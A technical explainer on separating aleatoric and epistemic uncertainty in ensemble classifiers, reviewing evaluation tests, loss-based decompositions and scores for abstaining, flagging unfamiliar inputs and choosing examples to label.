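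This test is part of a protocol by de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They trained on seven shares of the data, from 1% to 100%, with the same class balance. On CIFAR-10, as the training data increased, EU from the entropy formulas fell as it should, but AU rose for all four training methods. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, a deep ensemble's AU on CIFAR-10 fell steeply instead.

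Training length is a likely reason for the difference. To avoid underfitting, de Jong and colleagues made the number of passes through the data inversely proportional to its size, so networks given 1% of the photos were trained on each photo 100 times as often as networks given the full set. Networks trained this way can memorise a small set and become overconfident, which lowers AU. A developer should therefore use held-out labelled data to choose when to stop training for each data size, and check calibration before concluding that the formulas are at fault.

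Pretraining also affects the two terms. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same ImageNet weights, EU was very small throughout, and AU fell with more data. Each term should have stayed constant in one of the experiments, but its average there had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the error rate. The ImageNet networks of Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, which may have contributed to their high correlations. Pretraining can't fully explain them, because the correlations were at least as high on CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, according to de Jong and colleagues.

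### Flipping a known share of the labels

Suppose every photo in a set clearly shows either a cat or a dog, so the true noise is 0. The developer then flips each label with a probability of 10%. The correct prediction for a cat photo is now 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, because about 10% of cat photos are labeled "dog". The true noise is now the entropy of this 90/10 split, 0.47 bits.

As the training set grows, AU should approach 0.47 bits and EU should approach 0. If AU settles at 0.19 bits, the members give the more likely label a probability of about 0.97, so they are overconfident. If AU stays well above 0.47 bits, something, such as strong regularisation, is pulling the predictions towards 50/50.

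All members should train on the same flipped labels, because new flips for each member would make the members differ more and raise EU. The expected increase in noise also depends on how noisy the labels were before flipping. If a photo's true cat probability was already 0.95, flipping 10% of labels lowers it to 0.86. The true noise then rises from 0.29 to 0.58 bits, an increase of 0.30 rather than the 0.47 expected with clean labels. With ten classes, moving 10% of clean labels evenly to the other nine gives 0.79 bits.

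Flipping the same share of labels for every group of photos tests whether AU has the right size, but not whether it ranks inputs correctly. To test the ranking, the developer can flip 5% of the labels for one group and 30% for another, which should give AU values of 0.29 and 0.88 bits.

De Jong and colleagues randomised between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. AU from the entropy formulas rose with the noise, while EU stayed fairly stable. In a rival method, which learns a separate variance for the raw class scores, both terms rose, although only AU should have. With all labels randomised, EU from the entropy formulas fell. The formulas require this because AU and EU sum to the predictive entropy, which cannot exceed log₂ K, so EU must be zero when AU reaches that maximum.

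De Jong and colleagues require EU to fall with more data and AU to rise with more noise. They also require each term to stay constant when only the other source of uncertainty changes. Without this, a method that returned TU under both names would pass, because TU also falls with more data and rises with more noise. They combine the four requirements into one error score, where 0 is perfect. Averaged over four data sets, the entropy formulas scored 0.36 to 0.46, depending on the training method, and the rival method scored 0.51 to 0.73.

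Their clearest success was a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its average EU had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate when they varied the amount of data, but the correlation's absolute value was only 0.015 when they varied the label noise. AU passed only half of its test. It followed the label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with the error rate also had an absolute value of 0.95 when only the amount of data changed.

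Correlations like these can mislead because they ignore the size of a change. If average AU rose linearly with the error rate, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 bits, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation near 0 can also hide a large change. If EU were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 bits at three evenly spaced noise levels, its correlation with noise would be 0. Plotting both terms in bits avoids these problems.

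### Leaving out a class

For this test, the developer removes one class from the training data and checks whether EU is higher for photos of that class than for photos of the remaining classes. The AUROC for EU should be well above 0.5 and higher than the AUROC for AU. The test is worth repeating with different classes, because an unfamiliar animal is harder to detect among cats and dogs than an unfamiliar vehicle is.

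In Christensen and colleagues' EfficientNet experiments, epistemic uncertainty often failed this test, and the number of ensemble members had no clear effect on which term did better.

The chest X-ray study, which used artificially degraded images instead of a missing class, had more success. With both architectures, EU beat AU for deep ensembles and for shallow ensembles, whose members share most of one network. For many other methods, AU did as well as EU or better. Baur and colleagues recommend caution with the split, partly because they expected AU and EU to be uncorrelated, but their ensembles did separate the terms on the task meant for EU.

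The result can depend on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. Wizgall and colleagues trained models to rate white wines and used EU to detect red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and a deep ensemble detected them with an AUROC of 0.97. Several Gaussian-process methods did slightly better. After the two groups were matched for distance from the training data, the ensemble's AUROC dropped to 0.67, but it was now the best method. One Gaussian-process method fell from 0.98 to 0.53, although its EU was among the most accurate in the main benchmark.

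If EU fails this test, it is a poor detector of one kind of unfamiliar input, but it may still estimate avoidable loss well. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector depends only on how common an input is in unfamiliar data and in familiar data, not on its labels.

### Checking against known probabilities

With synthetic data, the developer can compare both terms with the correct values for each input. Suppose two kinds of animal are equally common, and their weights follow bell curves centred on 4 kg and 6 kg, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. For an animal weighing w kg, the log-odds of the heavier kind are 2w − 10. At 5 kg, the probability of the heavier kind is 0.5 and the true noise is 1 bit. At 6 kg, the probability is 0.88 and the true noise is 0.53 bits.

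With enough data, AU should be close to these values. EU should match the KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the true probabilities, at least on average over many inputs and training sets. If the divergence is much larger than EU, the members share an error. Wizgall and colleagues found this pattern in all 17 of their regression methods. EU followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the avoidable loss, which also includes the predictor's systematic error.

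Pairing real inputs with artificial targets, as the regression benchmark does, also suits classifiers. A developer can train one model on the real data, treat its probabilities as the truth, and draw new labels from them. That model should be a different kind from the ensemble's members, because methods did better in the benchmark when the artificial data matched their assumptions.

### Comparing with human annotators

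The true class probabilities of real photos are unknown, but several people can label each photo. If the two terms separate, ranking the photos by AU should match their ranking by annotator disagreement more closely than ranking them by EU does. EU may still correlate with disagreement if the ambiguous photos are also the ones least like the training data.

A few annotators aren't enough to measure the noise in one photo. If the true cat probability is 0.9, four annotators will all agree 66% of the time, and the measured entropy is then 0 instead of 0.47 bits. With fifty annotators, the average underestimate is only about 0.01 bits. Annotators may also disagree because some lack expertise, which isn't noise in the image.

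The X-ray study used labels marked as uncertain instead of repeated labels. Nearly all methods achieved an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.62 in identifying images with these labels, even using each method's best score. The ensembles therefore did not match their success with degraded images when detecting aleatoric uncertainty.

The most thorough tests of both terms together come from segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether AU and EU each capture ambiguity and unfamiliarity. They compared maps of each term with maps of annotator disagreement to test for ambiguity, and measured how well each term picked out images of a new kind to test for unfamiliarity.

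Kahl and colleagues found that the two terms separated on simulated images, but that this didn't necessarily carry over to real ones. The simulated images showed spheres and cubes with blurred borders, which three artificial annotators drew differently. The unfamiliar images had new colours, shapes or positions. The real images included lung scans with outlines from four annotators. For these scans, the models were trained on benign nodules, and malignant ones appeared only in testing.

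They also used street scenes, randomly swapping the labels of five classes with a probability of one third. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, object that this imitates real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce it perfectly. The same objection applies to any label-flipping test. Passing one shows that AU can measure noise with a simple pattern, but disagreement among real annotators is rarely that simple.

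Their own study combined four ways of modelling ambiguity with five ways of varying the model, giving 19 workable combinations. They tested these on three medical data sets with four or five annotators per image. In theory, EU should be better for detecting unfamiliar images, AU for matching annotator disagreement, and TU for calibration. This held for most combinations and tasks. Ensembles separated the terms best. An ensemble of ordinary networks had an average performance rank between 1.6 and 4.8 out of 19, depending on the data set.

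To score separation, they used the ratio of the favoured term's performance to the other's, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They caution that the score doesn't measure statistical dependence and is mainly useful for comparing models on the same task. Weak detectors can also score higher than strong ones. AUROCs of 0.52 for EU and 0.40 for AU give a score of 0.17, while 0.95 and 0.85 give only 0.07, even though an AUROC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. Developers should report both AUROCs alongside any such score.

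Average EU was less than a fifth of average AU for every combination that varied the model. Christensen and colleagues treat this as epistemic collapse, but the ratio alone can't show whether the networks lacked knowledge in ways that EU didn't measure.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether two terms work better than one. They proved that when a system must limit both its total loss and its avoidable loss (regret) on the inputs it accepts, the best score for choosing those inputs is a weighted sum of the true noise and the true regret. Well-separated estimates should therefore help wherever total loss and regret rank the inputs differently. On most of their data sets, the two rankings were too similar to test this. On two sets where the rankings clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's AU and EU typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better of its single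 scores.

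## Choosing the measure for abstaining, flagging inputs and requesting labels

Paplhám and colleagues gained little by combining AU and EU, so a system can usually rank its inputs by a single score. The right score depends on the decision. For example, the developer of a pet app may want it to pass doubtful photos to a person, report photos unlike any in the training data, or pick out the photos most worth labelling. EU isn't the best score for every one of these tasks.

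### Terms built from a loss function

The entropy split measures uncertainty as expected log loss, and other losses give other splits. Hofman and colleagues use one recipe for all of them. Write ℓ(r, k) for the loss when the forecast is r and the label turns out to be class k. Then

TU = Σ_k q_k ℓ(q, k)

AU = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ℓ(p_m, k)

EU = TU − AU

If one of the members, picked at random, gives the true probabilities, TU is the expected loss of the averaged prediction. AU is the expected loss if the developer knew which member that was and used its prediction instead. EU, the difference between the two, is how much that knowledge would reduce the expected loss.

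With log loss, ℓ(r, k) = −log₂ r_k, and the recipe reproduces the entropy terms. Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the classes. Its total term is 1 − Σ_k q_k², and its epistemic term is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. Zero-one loss is 1 if the forecast's top class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its total term is 1 minus the highest averaged probability, and its aleatoric term is 1 minus each member's highest probability, averaged over the members.

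The table applies all three losses to two of the worked inputs. In input B, the members give cat probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, and in input C they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Loss | B: TU | B: AU | B: EU | C: TU | C: AU | C: EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Brier | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

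Zero-one EU is 0 for input C because no member prefers dog. Even if the undecided member were right, "cat" would be as good as any other answer. For input B, the best answer depends on which member is right, and zero-one EU is close to 0.5, its maximum for two classes.

Zero-one EU therefore ignores every disagreement that leaves the top class unchanged. If one member gives cat a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, zero-one EU is 0, while log EU is 0.27 bits and Brier EU is 0.12. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, attributes this to the zero-one loss, which a forecast can minimise without giving the true probabilities.

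Brier EU and log EU both respond to any difference between members, but log EU gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

With two classes, all three total terms rank inputs in the same order, because each one falls as the averaged prediction moves away from 50/50. With three or more classes, their rankings can differ. Suppose the app also recognises rabbits, and its averaged prediction is cat 0.5, dog 0.5 and rabbit 0 for one photo, and cat 0.6, dog 0.2 and rabbit 0.2 for another. The second photo has the higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1) and the higher Brier total (0.56 against 0.50). But if the probabilities are right, the app's top answer will be wrong for 50% of photos like the first and 40% of photos like the second. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers should therefore use the zero-one loss ranking, which rejects the first photo before the second.

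### Abstaining

Hofman and colleagues prove which order of rejecting inputs is best. They judge a system that can abstain by the area under its loss-rejection curve, which plots the average loss on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. A smaller area is better.

Number the n test inputs in the order in which the system would accept them, and write c_j for the expected loss on input j. If the system accepts the first k inputs, its average loss is (c₁ + … + c_k)/k. The area is the mean of these averages for k from 1 to n. Input j appears in every average from k = j onwards, so its total weight is

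1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Earlier inputs get larger weights, so the area is smallest when the inputs are sorted from lowest to highest expected loss. For expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the area is 0.16 in that order and 0.31 in reverse.

The developer doesn't know the true expected losses, but the ensemble's estimate of the averaged prediction's expected loss is TU, computed with the loss used in the test. So the system should reject the inputs with the highest TU. If all errors have the same loss, these are the inputs whose top class has the lowest averaged probability.

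This score doesn't require the split. The ensemble still helps, because its averaged prediction is usually better than a single network's. The proof also implies that neither AU nor EU is the right score for rejection, so Hofman and colleagues question the common practice of judging the two terms by rejection curves, as in the forest experiments described earlier.

The test of this result used a random forest of 20 shallow trees that predicts forest cover type from map data. The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over three runs.

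| Loss measured by the test | Ranked by log TU | Ranked by Brier TU | Ranked by zero-one TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the two losses clearly helped on the test scored by counting mistakes, where ranking by zero-one TU instead of entropy cut the area from 0.234 to 0.204. On the other two tests, the matching score practically tied with the best one. Results on a second data set, of poker hands, were similar, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

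Using the wrong term also made results worse. On the forest-cover data, when the test counted mistakes, the best aleatoric term scored 0.225 and the best epistemic term scored 0.233, which is no better than entropy. On the poker hands, zero-one TU scored 0.156, the best epistemic term 0.193 and the best aleatoric term 0.233.

The proof assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are right, and Hofman and colleagues warn that a poor ensemble weakens the benefit. If all members share an error, a wrong answer can have a very low TU, and changing the loss will not correct this.

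Some systems answer with a single network and use the others only to judge its uncertainty. For these, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* recommends a total term for that particular network. If the network's prediction is p, the term is

TU = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_k log₂ p_mk

This score is high if the network is uncertain or if the other members give its top-ranked classes a low probability. Tests on four image datasets used ten-member ensembles and averaged accuracy over acceptance rates from 50% to 100%. When a single network made the predictions, accuracy was 88.24% with this score, 88.12% with the entropy of the averaged prediction and 87.50% with the network's own entropy. When the averaged prediction was used instead, its entropy gave 90.23% and the score gave 89.46%. Matching the score to the model that makes the predictions therefore helps, but using the averaged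 prediction raised accuracy far more.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Hofman and colleagues compared the epistemic terms on out-of-distribution inputs, using deep ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Log EU (the mutual information) separated CIFAR-10's test photos from CIFAR-100's with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.852 for Brier EU and 0.762 for zero-one EU. The measures ranked in the same order when the out-of-distribution inputs were photos of places or house numbers.

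Log EU also came first in every comparison that used Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation, including tests with networks trained on ImageNet and on photos of food. The gap was sometimes very large. With dropout on an ImageNet network, log EU detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.580 for Brier EU.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that log EU does well because log loss penalizes overconfidence severely. Zero-one EU does badly because it counts members as agreeing when they give an unfamiliar photo the same wrong label, however much their confidence differs. Log EU may also benefit from matching the training loss, since most classifiers are trained on log loss. *From Risk to Uncertainty* found that out-of-distribution detection was almost always better when the uncertainty measure used the same loss as the training.

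 The only two exceptions in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) were near-ties.

These comparisons show that log EU is the best of the three epistemic terms, but they don't compare it with TU. *On Information-Theoretic Measures* does, and an epistemic measure came first in only one of its 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. Measures of total uncertainty did best on average. The researchers suggest that the image sets contain little label noise. If few familiar photos are ambiguous, uncertainty of any kind is a sign that a photo is unfamiliar, and subtracting AU discards useful evidence.

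On CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruption, such as blur, epistemic measures instead detected moderate corruption better than total or aleatoric ones, and all three did equally well at the highest severity. Hofman and colleagues also caution that the best measure may depend on how the inputs are unfamiliar. A developer should try both entropy and log EU on examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to meet. The case for log EU is stronger where many familiar inputs are ambiguous, since entropy would wrongly flag them as unfamiliar.

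### Requesting labels

Hofman and colleagues got the best results from zero-one EU when choosing examples to label. It needed the fewest labels on handwritten digits and two sets of medical images, and it also did well on three other data sets. They used Monte Carlo dropout instead of an ensemble, drawing 20 predictions for each candidate. Training started with 100 to 1,000 labelled images, depending on the data set, and the system requested the same number again in each of 50 rounds.

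They argue that a label is most useful where plausible models disagree about the top class. Where the models agree on that class, a new label may change their confidence but probably won't change the answer. This argument fits the test, which counted wrong answers.

The score is harder to use with a small ensemble. Five networks often agree on the top class for most candidates, and those candidates all score exactly 0. If the developer wants 500 labels and only 200 candidates score above 0, the other 300 have to be chosen arbitrarily. Ranking the tied candidates by log EU avoids this.

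Other experiments give reason to doubt that an epistemic score is necessary. *On Information-Theoretic Measures* used ensembles of five small networks and didn't include zero-one EU. On handwritten digits, with 20 labels to start and five added at a time, entropy did as well as log EU. Random choice beat every score until there were about 100 labels, perhaps because members trained on so little data give no useful signal. On photos of clothing, with 1,000 labels to start, entropy and AU both beat the epistemic measures, and beyond about 1,500 labels random choice did slightly better than them too.

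Such image sets have fairly clean labels. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that when labels are noisy, selecting inputs by entropy directs labelling towards the noisy ones, the problem BALD was designed to solve. Entropy is therefore reasonable for clean labels, but an epistemic term is safer when the labels are noisy.

A developer can test how well each score selects examples to label without paying for new labels, by hiding most of the existing labels and using each score to choose which to reveal. If no score helps the classifier reach the target accuracy with fewer labels than random selection, random selection is better because it also keeps the training set representative.

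The developer may also have to choose between more labels and better features. *JUCAL* suggests comparing EU and AU over a whole data set, and collecting more labels if EU dominates or better features if AU does. But a small, confident ensemble has a higher AU than EU almost by construction, and scarce data can also raise AU. Comparing a model trained on half of the data with one trained on all of it gives more direct evidence of whether more labels would help.

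### Comparing the members in pairs

Log EU compares each member with the averaged prediction. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. In input B, the average is 50/50, but every member is nearly certain of one class or the other. If one of the members is right, the average is wrong. They therefore compare the members with one another:

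pairwise EU = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j)

AU stays the same, and the new total is AU plus pairwise EU. Pairwise EU is the expected extra log loss when one randomly chosen member makes the prediction and a second randomly chosen member is right. For input C it is 0.24 bits, about twice the log EU of 0.12. Some versions divide by M(M − 1) to leave out each member's comparison with itself, which gives 0.32. Pairwise EU exceeds log EU by the average KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the members' predictions.

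Most systems that have an ensemble answer with its averaged prediction, and for these log EU gives the expected reduction in log loss from learning which model is correct. The objection that the average need not match any plausible model is correct, but it doesn't change this result. Pairwise EU gives the expected reduction for a system that answers with a random member.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet-O, the set of unfamiliar photos, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table shows the AUROC for separating each set from ordinary ImageNet photos.

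| Members | ImageNet-O: log EU | ImageNet-O: pairwise EU | ImageNet-A: log EU | ImageNet-A: pairwise EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Shared network, separate last layers | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Different pretrained networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Pairwise EU helped when the members shared most of a network. When each member had its own network, it made no difference on one dataset and did slightly worse on the other. *On Information-Theoretic Measures*, a later paper by the same four researchers, tested it for requesting labels, and it was the worst score on handwritten digits. Pairwise EU is worth trying with dropout or shared networks, but there is little reason to prefer it for a deep ensemble.

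### Measuring each class separately

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. For class k, the variance-based terms are

TU_k = q_k(1 − q_k)

AU_k = (1/M) Σ_m p_mk(1 − p_mk)

EU_k = v_k

where v_k is the variance of the members' probabilities for the class. Added up over the classes, they equal the Brier terms. In input C, each class has a total of 0.16, of which 0.13 is aleatoric and 0.03 epistemic, and doubling these gives the Brier figures in the first table.

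Mistakes about different classes can have very different consequences. If only one subtype of a disease calls for an expensive treatment, a doctor needs to know how uncertain the system is about that subtype. The paper's example is an ensemble trained on body scans of patients with melanoma, lung cancer or lymphoma. For one scan, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for the other two cancers. The researchers suggest that an expert could then label more cases of those two cancers instead of all three. This is one example, and they didn't test whether labeling this way leads to a better classifier.

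The variances, summed over the classes, did about as well as the entropy terms. With five networks trained on photos of clothing, the variance-based EU detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.882, against 0.895 for log EU. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.761 for the variance-based EU and 0.760 for log EU. The curves for abstaining were also very close. The main drawback is that variance shrinks for rare classes, where mistakes are often the most serious.

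If the developer knows the loss from each kind of error, the loss recipe can use those values directly. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 20 and a needless referral has a loss of 1. Three members give the disease a probability of 0.02 and a fourth gives 0.18, so the average is 0.06. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.20, and referral has an expected loss of 0.94 × 1 = 0.94. The system should therefore refer the patient, and TU is the expected loss of that choice, 0.94.

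If one of the first three members is right, the best action is to send the patient home, at an expected cost of 0.40. If the fourth is right, the best action is referral, at an expected cost of 0.82. AU is the mean of these costs over the four members, 0.505, and EU is 0.435. Zero-one EU is 0 because all four members predict that the patient is probably healthy. The cost-based EU is high because the best action under the fourth member's prediction differs from the best action under the other three.

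### Variance-gated ensembles

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, argue that only the two leading classes matter for deciding whether to trust a prediction. Write q₁ and q₂ for their averaged probabilities, and s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations of the members' probabilities. The score compares the lead with the disagreement:

R = (q₁ − q₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

score = 1 − (1 − e^−R) q₁

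For input C, the lead is 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.2 (dividing by M − 1), so R is 1.5 and the score is 0.38. If all four members had given cat 0.8, R would be very large and the score would be 0.20, the same as zero-one TU. Disagreement between members therefore raises the score above zero-one TU.

The score doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When the two leading classes tie, R is 0 and the score is 1, whether the members all give 50/50 (input A) or contradict one another (input B). The score also jumps when the members agree exactly, from 0.49 if they all give cat a probability of 0.51 to 1 if they all give it 0.50.

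On CIFAR-10, the score ranked photos in almost the same order as log EU, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for a deep ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100 the correlation fell to 0.77, since the score leaves out disagreement about the other 98 classes. With an ensemble that had five last layers, the score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photos with an AUROC of 0.94, and the difference from log EU was within the variation between runs. Gillis and colleagues' main experiments don't measure how many wrong answers each score would catch, although the score is meant for catching them.

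The score is also faster to compute. With 100 members and 1,000 classes, it took 0.5 microseconds per input, compared with 2.9 for log EU and 176 for pairwise EU. With five members, log EU took only 0.8 microseconds, so the difference is negligible for an ordinary deep ensemble.

A related layer applies the same idea during training by lowering the probability of classes on which the members disagree, then rescaling each member's probabilities to sum to 1. On CIFAR-10, this raised a deep ensemble's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.5% and halved the variance between members. However, the members no longer train independently, so a low EU from such an ensemble is partly caused by the layer.

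### Sets of probabilities

All the measures so far depend on how many members give each prediction. A *credal set* keeps only the range of plausible probabilities, without weighting them by plausibility. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a split in which total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, the aleatoric part is the lowest, and the epistemic part is the difference.

For input C, the set runs from 0.5 to 0.9. The highest entropy is 1 bit and the lowest is 0.47, so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. For a coin we know nothing about, the set runs from 0 to 1 and the epistemic part is 1 bit, the maximum. This result addresses the criticism that the entropy split attributes most of the uncertainty about such a coin to noise.

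The drawback is sensitivity to outliers. If 99 members gave cat 0.9 and one gave 0.5, the result would be the same as for input C, while log EU would fall to about 0.007 bits. Adding members can widen the set but never narrow it, so a developer who builds a set from an ensemble has to decide which members are plausible enough to include.

### Setting a threshold

A ranking is enough for requesting labels, because the budget determines how many inputs to take. Abstaining and flagging need a threshold. To set one for abstaining, the developer needs labelled examples that played no part in training, drawn from the same kind of inputs that the system will meet in use:

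1. Compute the score for each example with the final ensemble, and sort the examples from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Choose the cut-off. If reviewers can handle 10% of the inputs, use the score that 10% of the examples exceed. If the error rate must stay below 1%, accept as many examples as possible from the low end while the error rate among them stays below 1%.
3. Measure the error rate again on a second labelled set. The first set gives too favourable a result, because the developer chose the cut-off to suit it.

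The second set has to be large enough, because even if the system makes no mistakes on 300 accepted examples, the true error rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

If the averaged probabilities are well calibrated, the costs alone determine the threshold for zero-one TU. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review and the reviewer is always right, the system should send the reviewer any input whose chance of error exceeds 1/20, meaning any input whose top class has a probability below 0.95. Gillis and colleagues propose a similar rule, accepting a prediction only if their ratio R exceeds a chosen threshold. The prediction for input C would pass with a threshold of 1 but not with 2.

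For flagging, the developer can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, without labels. Choosing the score that 1% of these inputs exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With 1,000 examples, only ten lie above the threshold, so the actual rate could easily be 1.5%. The developer has to measure separately how many unfamiliar inputs the system catches, and has to set a new threshold if the number or size of the ensemble's members changes.

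### Which term to use

The table assumes that the system answers with the averaged prediction.

| Task | Term to use | Ensemble it needs | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when all mistakes cost the same | Zero-one TU, which is 1 minus the highest averaged probability | About five members | Errors on held-out data fall steadily as the system rejects more inputs |
| Abstain when users rely on the probabilities | TU for the loss that matters to them, such as entropy for log loss | About five members, with good calibration | The averaged probabilities match the observed frequencies |
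| Abstain when some mistakes cost more | TU computed from the actual costs | Enough training examples of the costly class for reliable probabilities | The total cost on held-out data falls, including reviews |
| Flag unfamiliar inputs | Log EU or entropy, whichever does better in the check | Separately trained networks, five or more | AUROC on several kinds of unfamiliar input, with ambiguous familiar ones included |
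| Request labels where labels are noisy | Zero-one EU, with log EU to break ties | Ten or more members, with data weights varied as well as seeds if data are scarce | It beats random choice when the developer hides existing labels and reveals them in the order of the score |
| Request labels where labels are clean | Entropy, or the epistemic terms if they do better | Five or more members | The same test against random choice |
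| Choose between more labels and better features | EU, AU and the error rate together | Two ensembles of equal size, one trained on half of the data | EU and the error rate both fall clearly with the full data if more labels are likely to help |
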